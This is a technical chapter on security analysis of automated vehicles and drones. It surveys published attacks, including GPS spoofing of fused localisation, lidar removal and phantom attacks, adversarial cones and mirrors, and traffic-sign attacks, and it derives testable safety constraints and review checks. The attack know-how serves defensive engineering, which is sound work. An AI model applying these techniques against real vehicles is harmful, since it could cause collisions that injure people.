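Waiting for two sensors to agree need not take long, because both can observe the road at the same moment, but waiting for successive readings from one sensor always takes time. The car in Shimizu and colleagues' simulation travels at 25 km/h, or 6.94 metres per second. This example adds two assumptions that do not come from the simulation. The car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, as it might on a damp road, and its sensor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds.

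The distance the car needs is the distance it travels during confirmation plus its braking distance:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the confirmation time and a the deceleration. Braking alone takes 6.94² / 12 = 4.0 metres. In the worst case, the pedestrian appears just after a reading, so two readings take 0.2 seconds and nine take 0.9.

| Readings needed | Travelled during confirmation at 25 km/h | Total distance at 25 km/h | Total distance at 50 km/h |
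|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 m | 5.4 m | 18.9 m |
| 9 | 6.3 m | 10.3 m | 28.6 m |

If the car is travelling at 25 km/h and a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, it stops with 2.6 metres to spare under the two-reading rule. Under the nine-reading rule, the car has only 1.75 metres left when it starts to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h.

The 9-out-of-12 rule that Shimizu and colleagues tested needs at least nine readings to confirm a pedestrian. If an attacker spoils three of the twelve, the car needs all twelve, travels 8.3 metres while collecting them, and has to detect the pedestrian at 12.4 metres. Each additional tenth of a second for processing and brake-pressure build-up adds about 0.7 metres. At higher speeds, the car travels farther during confirmation, but that distance is a smaller share of the required detection distance because braking distance grows with the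 square of speed.

The calculation supplies the two missing values in SC1, Shimizu and colleagues' constraint that the car must brake within a defined time when an object is within a defined distance. A designer cannot choose them separately, because at this speed a limit of 0.2 seconds requires a distance of at least 5.4 metres, and a limit of 0.9 seconds requires at least 10.3 metres. If only 8 metres of the street are visible, the designer has to shorten the confirmation or lower the speed.

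Gentle braking during confirmation recovers some of the distance. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared from the first of the nine readings and fully after the ninth, it needs 8.0 metres to stop instead of 10.3, which is barely enough of a reduction to avoid hitting this pedestrian. A phantom that disappears before the ninth reading would slow the car by less than 6 km/h.

However, confirmation only filters out errors that come and go. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) studied lidar attacks in simulated motorway driving, where adversarial objects cause persistent perception errors while a car follows another or a vehicle cuts in ahead. The attacks do not modify the control software. Adding a second kind of sensor protects against persistent errors better than waiting longer for confirmation.

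### From loss scenarios to attack paths

An analyst can trace one braking command by hand, but a complete driving system has too many connections to trace this way. Yuri Gil Dantas and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology*. They read Apollo's code and modelled its driving functions, with 61 software components and six sensors. They then identified four hazards with a conventional hazard assessment and used STPA to find 21 loss scenarios that could cause those hazards.

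In one loss scenario, the planning software sends a wrong path to the control software, which then brakes too weakly to avoid a collision. Dantas and colleagues record the sender, the receiver, the message and what is wrong with it. From these details, they identify what needs protection (the planning and control software, the message between them, and the computer they run on) and what kind of protection it needs. An attacker could do harm by violating the message's integrity if the scenario involves a wrong message, or its availability if the message is missing.

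A program called LAUFEN then searches the model for ways an attacker could reach those targets. It follows a few rules, which together form the intruder model:

- An outsider can reach every public interface, including all the sensors, Bluetooth and the car's external communication unit.
- An outsider who can reach one connection point can also reach any point that receives data from it.
- An outsider can attack any message that the software produces from data passing through a point within reach.
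- An insider controls a software component and can attack messages that lack cryptographic protection.

LAUFEN found 152 attack paths for outsiders in about one second and 94 for insiders in less than a tenth of a second. Of the outsider paths, 110 start at a camera, lidar, radar or GPS receiver.

The intruder model assumes that an attacker can always reach those sensors and that a false reading can always affect whatever lies downstream. It leaves out range, aim, timing and the possibility that fusion rejects the reading, and it does not distinguish a hidden object from a phantom. The lidar has 27 paths and the front radar 10, but these counts reflect how the modelled car is wired, not which sensor is easier to deceive. Such strong assumptions suit a worst-case method because no sensor attack is excluded as unlikely. But an engineer has to look elsewhere for the times and distances that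 a testable constraint needs.

Dantas and colleagues conclude that digital signatures would in principle deal with all 94 insider paths, because a receiver could then reject a forged message. The rule for outsiders rightly makes no exception for signed messages, because if a spoofed lidar leads the perception software to report an object that isn't there, the software will sign that report like any other.

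LAUFEN finds the paths automatically, but the researchers chose the countermeasures. They looked for points that many paths share and found that protecting two points in the network could cover 62 paths, all starting at a camera, the GPS receiver or a radar. One suggestion is a firewall at such points. That would stop malicious network traffic, but a false GPS position arrives in a well-formed message from the car's own receiver, so a firewall that only filters traffic would let it through. Checking the data against another sensor at the same point would be more useful.

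They do propose such a check for traffic lights. LAUFEN had flagged the component that receives traffic-light information by radio, and the researchers found in the code that Apollo gives this information priority over what its cameras detect. A false radio message could therefore make the car run a red light. Their countermeasure compares the two sources and, if they differ, alerts the driver or puts the car into a safe state. In a driverless car, only the safe state would help. It would also let an attacker hold the car at a green light by sending a false red, but this is usually less dangerous than running a red light.

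### Flying out of a spoofer's range

A car can often stop when its sensor data is suspect, but a drone with suspect GPS data has to stay in the air or find somewhere to land, and it may be unable to hold its position while it does so. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (Wan, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the drone instead leave the area where the false signal works. The paper does not use STPA, but its controller design shows how an engineer could implement a constraint that limits harm.

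The drone normally flies towards its destination in what they call robust control mode. At each step, a detector compares the GPS position with the position that the drone expected from its previous estimate. It squares the difference, scales it by the expected error to get a value q, and adds q to a running score S:

new S = δ × old S + q

The factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives older differences less weight. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds c / (1 − δ), where c is a limit that q would rarely exceed by chance. In the simulation, δ is 0.15 and c is the value that q exceeds 1 per cent of the time.

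This catches sudden attacks quickly, but stealthy spoofing might never trigger the emergency mode. If q stays just below c at every step, the formula makes S approach c / (1 − δ) without ever passing it. The drone also keeps using GPS until the alarm, so a slow drift shifts its expected position too and keeps q small. The simulated attack was a sudden shift of 10 units in each direction, compared with a normal GPS error of about 1 unit.

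Once the alarm sounds, the drone stops using GPS and estimates its movement from inertial sensors, whose error keeps growing. Wan and colleagues therefore calculate an "escape time", during which the position error should stay tolerable with high confidence. In the simulation, this is 12.5 seconds (125 steps of 0.1 seconds) for a tolerable error of 3 units.

To escape, the drone has to locate the transmitter. The strength of the false signal falls with the square of the distance, but a single measurement could come from a weak transmitter nearby or a strong one farther away. The drone therefore combines its last five measurements, taken at different points along its path, to estimate the transmitter's position and power. It then keeps replanning its route to the destination so that it leaves the transmitter's range before the escape time runs out.

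Wan and colleagues give two versions of this planner. The first requires every route to lead to escape, with a margin for uncertainty. They prove that if such a route exists when the attack begins, the drone will get out in time with a chosen probability. Sometimes no such route exists, for example when a transmitter with a range of 70 units is switched on directly beneath the drone. The simulated drone flies at no more than 5 units per second, so it can cover at most 62.5 units in the 12.5 seconds it has to escape.

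The second version always produces a route, because it replaces the condition with a heavy penalty for being in range after the escape time. The simulations used this version, so the proof does not cover their results. The drone left in time for all four ranges tested, from 10 to 70 units, and in the main example its position error stayed below 3 units. But the attack began as the drone flew into range, so it was near the edge and could escape more easily than if the transmitter had been beneath it.

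The corresponding constraint, inferred from their design, could read: "After detecting GPS spoofing, the autopilot must stop using GPS and leave the transmitter's range within 12.5 seconds, with a position error of less than 3 units throughout." A tester can check both limits. The constraint also needs a fallback, such as landing at once if the ground below is clear, for when no escape route exists.

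The escape route can be dangerous if it crosses a motorway or a no-fly zone. An engineer could exclude such areas by adding position limits to the planner, though the simulation limits only speed and acceleration. An attacker may also want the drone to leave. The reconnaissance drone's commanders cared more about the pictures than the aircraft, so a transmitter that drives the drone away from the area could cause the loss they ranked first.

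## Testing whether sensor fusion holds under attack

Fusing data from different types of sensors is the obvious remedy for both a hidden pedestrian and a false GPS position. The constraints might be "The car must combine its camera with lidar or radar when it looks for objects" and "The car must combine GPS with another source of position". A car can satisfy both and still crash, because neither specifies what the combined result must achieve during an attack. Attack experiments help to define that requirement, but the researchers who ran them did not use STPA-Sec, so the rewritten constraints in this section are inferences from their results.

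### What fusion has to assume

The argument for fusion is that different sensors detect different physical signals, so an attack on one may leave another unaffected. For example, a sticker does not change a radar echo, and a false satellite signal does not change a camera image. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe the underlying assumption that, unless an attacker targets every source at once, some fusion algorithm could always use an unaffected source to detect or prevent the attack. In Shimizu and colleagues' simulation, the car stopped for the pedestrian because the jammer affected its radar but not its camera.

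But a given car may not use an algorithm that could do this. Designers tune fusion for accuracy and let it favour whichever source seems most certain, so an attacker may only need to deceive that source. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe how hiding an object from the lidar can lead to a collision, but only when lidar dominates the fusion.

Sensors that use different physical principles also aren't necessarily independent. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes electromagnetic interference that disturbs a lidar's internal electronics and changes its output, even though the lidar measures with light.

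### When GPS takes over the estimate

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) attacked the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a driving system that already ran self-driving taxis in China. The software combines GPS, inertial sensors and lidar scans matched to a detailed map.

The researchers searched for the most damaging false GPS positions in 10-second stretches of a recorded drive. In 76 per cent of the stretches, fusion kept even these from shifting the car's estimated position by 0.895 metres, the error that would take a car off a local road. In artificial data without sensor noise, the shift never exceeded 0.076 metres, because the lidar corrected the position five times between one GPS reading and the next.

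In 14 per cent of the stretches, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. The explanation lies in the Kalman filter, the algorithm that merges the readings. It keeps an estimate of the car's position and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. When a reading arrives, the filter moves the estimate a fraction K of the way towards it. For a single coordinate,

K = P / (P + R)

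where P is the variance of the estimate and R the variance of the reading. The filter discards a reading as an outlier if its squared distance from the estimate, divided by P + R, is more than 3.841. An uncertain filter therefore accepts larger errors and also moves farther towards them.

The following invented example gives GPS and lidar readings a standard deviation of 0.2 metres each and ignores the car's movement between readings.

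| | Confident filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| Largest GPS error the filter accepts | 0.44 m | 0.88 m |
| Shift in the estimate that this error causes | 0.09 m | 0.70 m |
| Largest lidar disagreement the filter then accepts | 0.43 m | 0.53 m |

The confident filter accepts the next lidar reading, which pulls the estimate back. The uncertain filter's estimate has moved 0.70 metres, so the filter rejects the correct lidar position as an outlier. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. In Apollo it builds up over several readings, mostly when the filter and the lidar position are both unusually uncertain. Ordinary sensor noise and matching errors create these periods, and an attacker cannot directly observe or control them.

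The FusionRipper attack waits for such a period. On each of six recorded drives, with attempts lasting up to two minutes, at least 97 per cent of attempts produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3 per cent produced an error large enough to put it in the oncoming lane. Those figures use the attack settings that worked best on each drive. With settings chosen from other drives, the success rates averaged 84.2 and 80.7 per cent, which are better estimates for an attacker who cannot test every setting beforehand.

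The tests favoured the attacker by assuming that someone following the car could know its position to within centimetres. Five of the drives had no suitable map, so the researchers assumed a lidar that always reported the true position, which made the attack harder. In a simulator running the complete Apollo software, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another. The researchers did not attack a real vehicle. According to their account in Synced (2021), they notified 29 companies before publication; 17 began to investigate and one had started on a fix.

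*The Ghost Navigator* (2025) examines how a car's own motion, such as accelerating from a standstill or turning, affects GPS spoofing of fused localisation. Other researchers have attacked lidar localisation, which corrected the GPS in Apollo. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) does so for a vehicle that uses no inertial sensors or satellite positioning. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues extended such attacks to urban areas and indoor spaces, whose many distinctive features often defeat conventional lidar spoofing. They also detected the attacks and limited the drift using only standard equipment, by comparing the lidar position with movement measured by inertial sensors.

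These results weaken the constraint that the car must combine GPS with another source of position, because Apollo did exactly that. A better version would address the moment when the filter rejects the correct source:

"If the filter discards three lidar positions in a row, the car must treat its own position as unconfirmed and begin to slow down."

At Apollo's rate of five lidar positions a second, that takes about 0.6 seconds. The constraint assumes only that a long disagreement needs a response, not that the lidar is right. Its drawback is that rain or an outdated map could also slow the car.

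### A second opinion from the lane markings

Shen's 2022 dissertation, *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, proposed a defence called LD3, which uses a camera to measure how far the car is from the centre of its lane. Highly automated cars don't normally use this measurement for localisation because it can't tell them where they are on a map, but it can reveal a sideways error in their estimated position.

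LD3 compares the camera's measurement of lane position with the position that the fused estimate implies. Under attack, the two diverge quickly because the car steers against the drift. If the estimate drifts 0.35 metres to the right, the car steers 0.35 metres to the left, and the two differ by 0.7 metres. With Shen's settings, LD3 raises the alarm after a single difference above 0.7 metres or a run of differences above 0.6 metres.

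In tests on 562 attack recordings, LD3 detected every attack before the car touched a lane line and raised no false alarms. This result deserves some caution because all 562 recordings came from four drives, and Shen picked the settings that worked best on them. But LD3 also detected all 98 simulated attacks on a separate night drive of about 25 kilometres, again with no false alarms.

Detecting the attack was not enough to keep the car in its lane. Shen tested a simpler response in which the car brakes as hard as it can but keeps steering by the fused position. On one motorway drive, more than three quarters of the attacks still pushed the car as far sideways as the attacker wanted. LD3 blends the two measurements, gives less weight to the one with the larger recent deviations from the lane centre, and stops the car. With this response every car stopped inside its lane, although four of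 the motorway attacks pushed the car over a lane line before it stopped. Shen also tried LD3 on a test vehicle the size of a real car, which stopped in its lane. Without LD3, somebody had to stop it by hand.

This supports fusion with an independent source, provided that the constraint also covers the response:

"When the camera's lane position and the fused position differ by more than 0.7 metres, the car must stop within its lane and must not steer by the fused position alone while doing so."

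LD3 needs visible lane markings, but attackers can rarely exploit this because they cannot choose when the filter becomes uncertain. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts succeeded where there were no markings. A more serious limit is that Shen excludes simultaneous attacks on the localisation and the lane detection. The analyst also has to add a loss scenario in which an attacker triggers the stop on purpose.

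### One object that several sensors miss

Cao and colleagues attacked the assumption that LD3 depends on, but in object detection rather than localisation. A sticker barely affects a lidar because it changes an object's colours but not its shape, whereas a change of shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points. They therefore designed solid objects, such as a slightly worn-looking traffic cone, that the detection software for both sensors would miss.

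The researchers tested three types of object against the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, using 100 recorded driving scenes. The attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker knew the details of the software, and more than 91 per cent of attempts succeeded. Objects designed for one fusion algorithm also worked on another about 75 per cent of the time.

The physical evidence is less complete:

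- With a lidar mounted on a real vehicle, the software missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames.
- In a miniature set-up with both sensors, the object escaped detection at 85 to 90 per cent of 20 positions.
- In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

The study did not include a full-size test in which a moving car relied on both sensors. It also left out radar, which might have triggered a separate emergency brake. Cao and colleagues reply that emergency braking systems are imperfect and that a car behind may not stop in time.

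The number of sensors a system fuses is a poor measure of its protection against attack, even when one of them is radar. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports a later study that attacked camera, lidar and radar together with a single object. It also describes a 2022 attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that used only lidar spoofing and compromised all eight detection algorithms tested, including some that fused lidar with a camera.

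The adversarial cone is still a solid object that reflects laser light, even if the software doesn't recognise it. That suggests replacing "combine camera and lidar" with a constraint about the space in front of the car:

"The car must not drive into a space from which its lidar or radar receives steady echoes above road level, even if its software recognises no object there."

This causes more unnecessary braking, such as for a drifting plastic bag, but reduces reliance on learned recognition. It would not help if an attacker removed the echoes themselves.

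### Hiding a pedestrian at 60 km/h

Until recently, researchers had removed echoes only at short range and low speed. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attacks on moving vehicles, all at approach speeds of 5 km/h or less. In the paper's own test, the attack equipment stood beside a private test road and began its attack when the car was about 110 metres away. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian who stood 2 metres from the lane.

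They tested two lidars, the Hesai AT128 and the Livox Horizon. The Hesai uses pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether an incoming pulse carries the lidar's own pattern. They did not test the Livox against the new attack designed to get around that check. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
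|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The pedestrian stayed hidden from the Livox lidar until a car relying on that sensor could no longer stop in time.

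The last row for the Hesai lidar shows no effect from the attack at 20 metres, because the software missed the pedestrian just as often without it. Sato and colleagues describe this result as a drop to 50 per cent success, which they attribute mainly to their equipment failing to pick up the lidar's laser in some scans. A car that first detects the pedestrian at 30 metres has 10 metres, or 0.6 seconds, left before it must brake. Whether it stops depends on how many readings it needs to confirm the pedestrian and on how many the detector misses, which was half even without an attack.

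The high-speed tests measured only detection. To test for crashes, the researchers used a small automated vehicle running Autoware with lidar-based detection. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car at 5 km/h. In another test, it was travelling at 15 km/h when it stopped for a wall that did not exist. Limits at the test site prevented faster runs. All the tests took place on a straight, flat road, and the researchers knew the lidar's height in advance.

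Varying a lidar's timing, as the earlier constraint requires, prevents the kind of phantom wall used here, which worked only on an older lidar with a predictable scan. The removal attack on the Livox lidar still works because it needs no knowledge of the timing. Pulse fingerprinting makes removal harder, but in a stationary test the new attack still erased at least 96 per cent of the points in the target area on two lidars with fingerprinting.

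Sato and colleagues think that fusion with cameras or radar could reduce the danger, since their equipment tracks only one lidar, but they consider present fusion far from sufficient. They also recommend checking whether sensors are working and slowing down if they are not. Their removal attack resembles jamming and leaves a distinctive scatter of random points, which software should be able to recognise, though they did not build such a check. This supports the constraint that a car must slow down when it cannot confirm a working view, and it makes the condition more precise:

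If random points fill part of the lidar's forward view for 0.3 seconds, the car must stop treating that part as clear and must slow down enough to stop within the distance its camera or radar shows to be clear.

Mirrors get round all of these lidar defences more cheaply. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect a lidar's beams so that objects appeared or disappeared, and simulated attacks caused hazardous driving in Autoware. The returning pulses come from the lidar itself, so varied timing and fingerprinting would probably not reject them, and the attack need not produce any random scatter that a defence could recognise. A camera facing the same mirror may also see a reflected scene, so radar or a map that shows what should be there would be a better check than a second optical sensor.

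### Stop signs that cars remember

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that attacks on traffic signs were much less effective against commercial cars than laboratory results had suggested. They tested three published sign-hiding methods on four recent car models from leading brands. Counting the different signs and attack versions, they tried 30 combinations, three times each.

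Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar software. The cars drove at 5 mph in sunshine. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to its driver, and the tests did not measure whether a car would brake.

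Wang and colleagues suggest that the low rate is partly due to how the cars store signs. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position, even when the researchers removed the sign after one second and waited for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while a single success is enough to create a false sign.

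Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time at each chance will hide it all ten times in only 35 per cent of approaches (0.9¹⁰). An attack that creates a false sign 10 per cent of the time at each chance will succeed at least once in 65 per cent of approaches. Memory works like a rule that acts on any single reading, so it has the same weakness to false signs.

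Memory doesn't explain which cars resisted, though. The only car without memory withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the one car that failed had it. Differences between the recognition models probably matter too, and the tests cannot separate their effect from that of memory.

The study gives some support to a constraint that the car must remember signs, but an analyst should limit what a remembered sign can trigger:

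The car must remember a detected stop sign until it passes the sign. If the sign is not on the map, the car must slow gently and must not brake hard unless later readings confirm that the sign is there.

A map can be out of date, so the car shouldn't ignore an unmapped sign altogether.

### Whether difficult attacks can wait

Commercial sign recognition withstood most of these attacks. FusionRipper requires an attacker to follow a car and track it to within centimetres, and Sato and colleagues call their equipment costly. A carmaker with limited time could reasonably deal first with glare, fog and dirty lenses, which affect far more journeys. It could also argue that someone who wants to cause a crash can do so more simply, such as by throwing a rock.

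Attacks that are difficult now may become easier within a car's lifetime, which can exceed a decade. Lidar spoofing worked from 1 metre in a stationary test in 2015, from 10 metres against a vehicle moving at 5 km/h in 2023, and from 110 metres against one moving at 60 km/h in 2025. A carmaker may be able to update the fusion software, but adding a radar or replacing a lidar costs much more.

The reply is strongest for lidar and weaker for traffic signs, where attacks that worked on research models mostly failed on commercial cars. Some advances also help the defender, such as the varied timing and pulse fingerprinting in newer lidars, though manufacturers introduced these features to stop lidars from interfering with one another.

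An attack's difficulty is a better reason to postpone work on a scenario than to delete it. Constraints that also cover ordinary faults, such as slowing down when the lidar's view is unreliable, are worth adopting early whatever the likelihood of an attack. Hardware decisions are also worth making early because they are hard to reverse. For other scenarios, the analyst can write down why an attack is impractical and check whether that is still true. In 2023, the note for lidar removal could have read "nobody has done this to a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h", which was out of date by the end of February 2025.

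## Checking a finished analysis for missed scenarios

A finished analysis contains only the scenarios its analysts thought of, so a reviewer needs an outside source to check it for missing ones. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that the US Federal Aviation Administration had no technical criteria specific enough for judging an STPA. For sensor attacks, a reviewer can instead use the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which sorts published attacks into 34 categories and adds 12 attack routes that researchers had overlooked.

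### From a laser pulse to hard braking

The survey represents each attack as a System Error Propagation Graph. An attack node marks where the attacker's signal enters, error nodes mark components that contain or produce an error, and impact nodes mark physical results such as a collision. An error spreads along an arrow between nodes only if that arrow's condition holds.

Error nodes also have six attributes. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error, continuity is how steadily the error lasts from one sensor frame to the next, and distance is how far from the vehicle it appears. The other three are the error's intensity, whether it changes over time, and whether the vehicle is moving. The ratings are coarse. For example, an attack that succeeds in less than 90 per cent of frames is rated no higher than "medium" for continuity.

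The table follows the phantom vehicle that causes hard braking through the tracking software.

| Stage | Error at this stage | Condition for the error to spread further |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar detection | The lidar software detects a phantom vehicle at medium distance, in most frames | The lidar outweighs the camera in fusion |
| Fusion | The phantom enters the list of objects | It seems to move and has at least medium continuity |
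| Tracking | The phantom becomes a steady object, so continuity rises to high | Continuity is high and the phantom still seems to move |
| Prediction | Its expected path comes close to the car, so distance falls to close | The planner has to react to that path |
| Planning | The planner decides to brake hard | The error is close and the car is moving |

A false GPS position instead passes through localisation to planning and can end with the car off the road.

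These graphs run forwards from the attack, while STPA-Sec works backwards from the loss, so a reviewer can check one against the other. The last node in the graph should match an unsafe control action, and the errors before it should match a loss scenario. If the analysis includes the unsafe control action but not the loss scenario, the analysts have missed a cause. If it includes neither, they probably defined the losses or hazards too narrowly.

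Two experts drew each graph independently and then resolved their disagreements. The survey assumes separate modules for perception, planning and control, so it is a poor check on an end-to-end driving model.

### Eight findings and twelve overlooked routes

Six of the survey's eight findings explain why a successful attack on a sensor often does no harm to the vehicle. Sensor fusion blocks many attacks on a single sensor, yet researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against fusion. Attackers lose precision in bad weather or when they do not know the victim's software. Some attacks must last for many frames, and some must place the error close to the car, where the sensors collect the most data. A misread sign or a late detection causes harm only in certain traffic situations. Tests on a chain of research models can mislead because real driving software has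 additional steps. For example, researchers have attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

The other two findings are that tracking and prediction can amplify a small detection error, and that a wrong position can disturb detection, prediction and planning as well as localisation.

The first six findings can help an analyst set priorities. The last two are more useful for spotting omissions because they draw attention to the connections between modules, which are involved in most of the 12 overlooked routes.

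| | Overlooked route | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object's label keeps changing | Tracking loses the object |
| 2 | Camera or lidar data arrive late | Fusion combines different moments |
| 3 | The car's own position is wrong | Prediction misjudges other vehicles' paths |
| 4 | Lidar spoofing aimed at tracking | An object's track becomes unreliable |
| 5 | Lidar spoofing aimed at classification | The car treats an object as the wrong type |
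| 6 | An object that camera and lidar both misclassify | The sensors agree on the wrong type |
| 7 | Detection errors chosen to mislead later modules | Tracking and prediction fail as well |
| 8 | Sound or electromagnetic interference blurs the camera image | Tracking loses or confuses objects |
| 9 | Coordinated attacks on camera and lidar | Object fusion fails |
| 10 | Coordinated attacks on GPS and inertial sensors | Position fusion fails |
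| 11 | Phantom objects chosen to exploit the planner | The car stops for something beside the road |
| 12 | A sequence of different attacks | The car stays blocked at a junction |

The last four are families of attacks, so a single scenario will not cover any of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first three routes on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Delaying the lidar data by one second made the fusion software fail to detect a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Shifting the car's own position by less than a metre made the prediction software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. The researchers introduced these errors into the data and software themselves, so the tests show what such errors can do but not how easily an attacker could cause them.

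### When a car becomes a motorcycle

In the test of the first route, the researchers changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracking software handles each type of object separately, so it started a new track for the motorcycle and discarded the car's track after half a second. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the nearby car no longer had a predicted path.

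Whether an STPA-Sec control structure exposes this route depends on its level of detail:

- With a single box for all the sensors, the analyst would ask what happens if the sensors report no object. They report one in every frame, so the route stays hidden.
- With separate boxes for fusion, tracking and prediction, as in the earlier four-sensor structure, the analyst would ask how tracking could lose a real vehicle. The obvious answer is that detection missed it, which is a different cause.
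- If the arrow from fusion to tracking also lists its contents (position, speed and label), the analyst can ask what happens when each one is wrong. A note that tracking separates objects by label then leads to the missing scenario.

The third level is enough, so the analyst does not have to examine the inside of the neural network. The scenario also shows why a mislabelled vehicle can matter even when the car would brake for either type of vehicle. Ghosh's entry "incorrectly classified object" covers the wrong label but not its effect on tracking.

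A suitable constraint, inferred from the test, is that the tracking software must keep an object's history when its label changes but its position and speed continue smoothly. An engineer can replay a recorded drive, change one label for half a second and check that the predicted path remains. The engineer should also test the case where a motorcycle emerges from behind a car, because the software could wrongly give it the car's history.

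### How far to trust the graphs

Fifteen vehicle security researchers each reviewed a graph of an attack paper that they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six aspects, such as the path and its conditions, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty. About three quarters thought an expert could draw a graph of a familiar paper in under an hour. These results support using the graphs to describe known attacks. They provide little evidence about completeness, because the reviewers were not asked to find attacks missing from the survey.

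Zhang and colleagues also had language models draw the graphs. They compared three models on one paper, then judged graphs that GPT-5 Thinking had drawn for a larger set of papers. They write that 65 to 70 per cent of these graphs had no structural errors, but their table of individual results shows 19 out of 35, or 54 per cent. At least six of the 16 flawed graphs included sensor fusion or a mismatch between sensors that the source paper had not described. A reviewer who relied on such a graph might wrongly assume that a car cross-checks its sensors.

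The model was better at suggesting ideas than at checking work. The researchers considered 101 of its 113 suggestions for stronger attacks reasonable, but its output helped correct the human graph for only four of the 35 papers. Newer models may do better. For now, a reviewer can reasonably use a model to suggest missing scenarios and then check each one, but a model's failure to find any is not evidence that the analysis is complete.

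### Five checks, in order

The order matters because an early check may add scenarios that the later checks then have to cover.

| Check | Sign of failure | Example from a published analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every sensor appears in a scenario | A sensor has no scenario, or only ones about its software or wiring | The reconnaissance drone's database search linked its GPS receiver only to Android flaws |
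| 2. The scenarios cover hidden and phantom objects | Nearly all the unsafe control actions are missing commands | Shimizu and colleagues at first treated needless braking as mere discomfort |
| 3. The scenarios include shared causes | Every scenario names exactly one sensor | Shimizu and colleagues' 102 attack scenarios attach each attack to one sensor |
| 4. The assumptions leave room for an attacker | An assumption holds only if nobody interferes | Sharma and colleagues assume that AEB always has predictions of where objects will move |
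| 5. Every constraint traces to a scenario and a test | A constraint has no scenario or no test, or a scenario has no constraint | Four of the six physical causes in Ghosh's table have no remedy |

For the first check, the reviewer can pick attacks on each sensor from the survey's 34 categories and look for matching scenarios. GPS does not detect objects, so the second check has to be adapted for it. The reviewer can ask whether a false position could make the vehicle leave its permitted area, and whether it could make the vehicle stop or turn unnecessarily.

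The third check is quick because four sensors form only six pairs. For each pair, the reviewer can ask whether a single object, light source, position estimate or clock could mislead both sensors. The clock is on the list because of the second overlooked route, where each sensor's data may be correct but fusion combines data from different moments.

For the fourth check, the reviewer should ask whether somebody outside the vehicle could make each assumption false. "The lenses are clean" clearly fails, because an outsider could dirty them. "The brakes work" may pass if the analysis covers only sensor attacks, but the report should state that limit.

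The fifth check works best in both directions. The reviewer should be able to trace each constraint to the scenario that justifies it and to a test with a pass mark, and each scenario to a constraint or a written reason for accepting the risk. Where that reason is a low risk rating, the reviewer should recalculate it, since Ghosh's lens-flare rating does not follow from the points assigned to it.

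### Whether two teams would find the same scenarios

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) defines repeatability as whether different analysts get the same results from the same method on the same system. Analysts can diverge early because they draw different control structures. The paper proposes fixed modelling steps and a minimum set of questions to reduce these differences, but does not test them with several teams. The search for causes adds more variation. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) reports that this step was the hardest in its STPA analysis and concludes that completeness depends on the participants' expertise and imagination.

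Experiments give some support to these concerns. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, had participants repeat their own analyses. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods tested, but its consistency and accuracy were weak to moderate, and the methods did not differ significantly.

Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, compared 30 expert analysts with each other. One of the methods they tested, STAMP-CAST, uses the same accident model as STPA to explain accidents that have already happened. Agreement with STAMP-CAST was again weak to moderate, though significantly higher than with the two alternative methods. Analysts looking for future attacks may well agree less, because they have no known accident to work back from.

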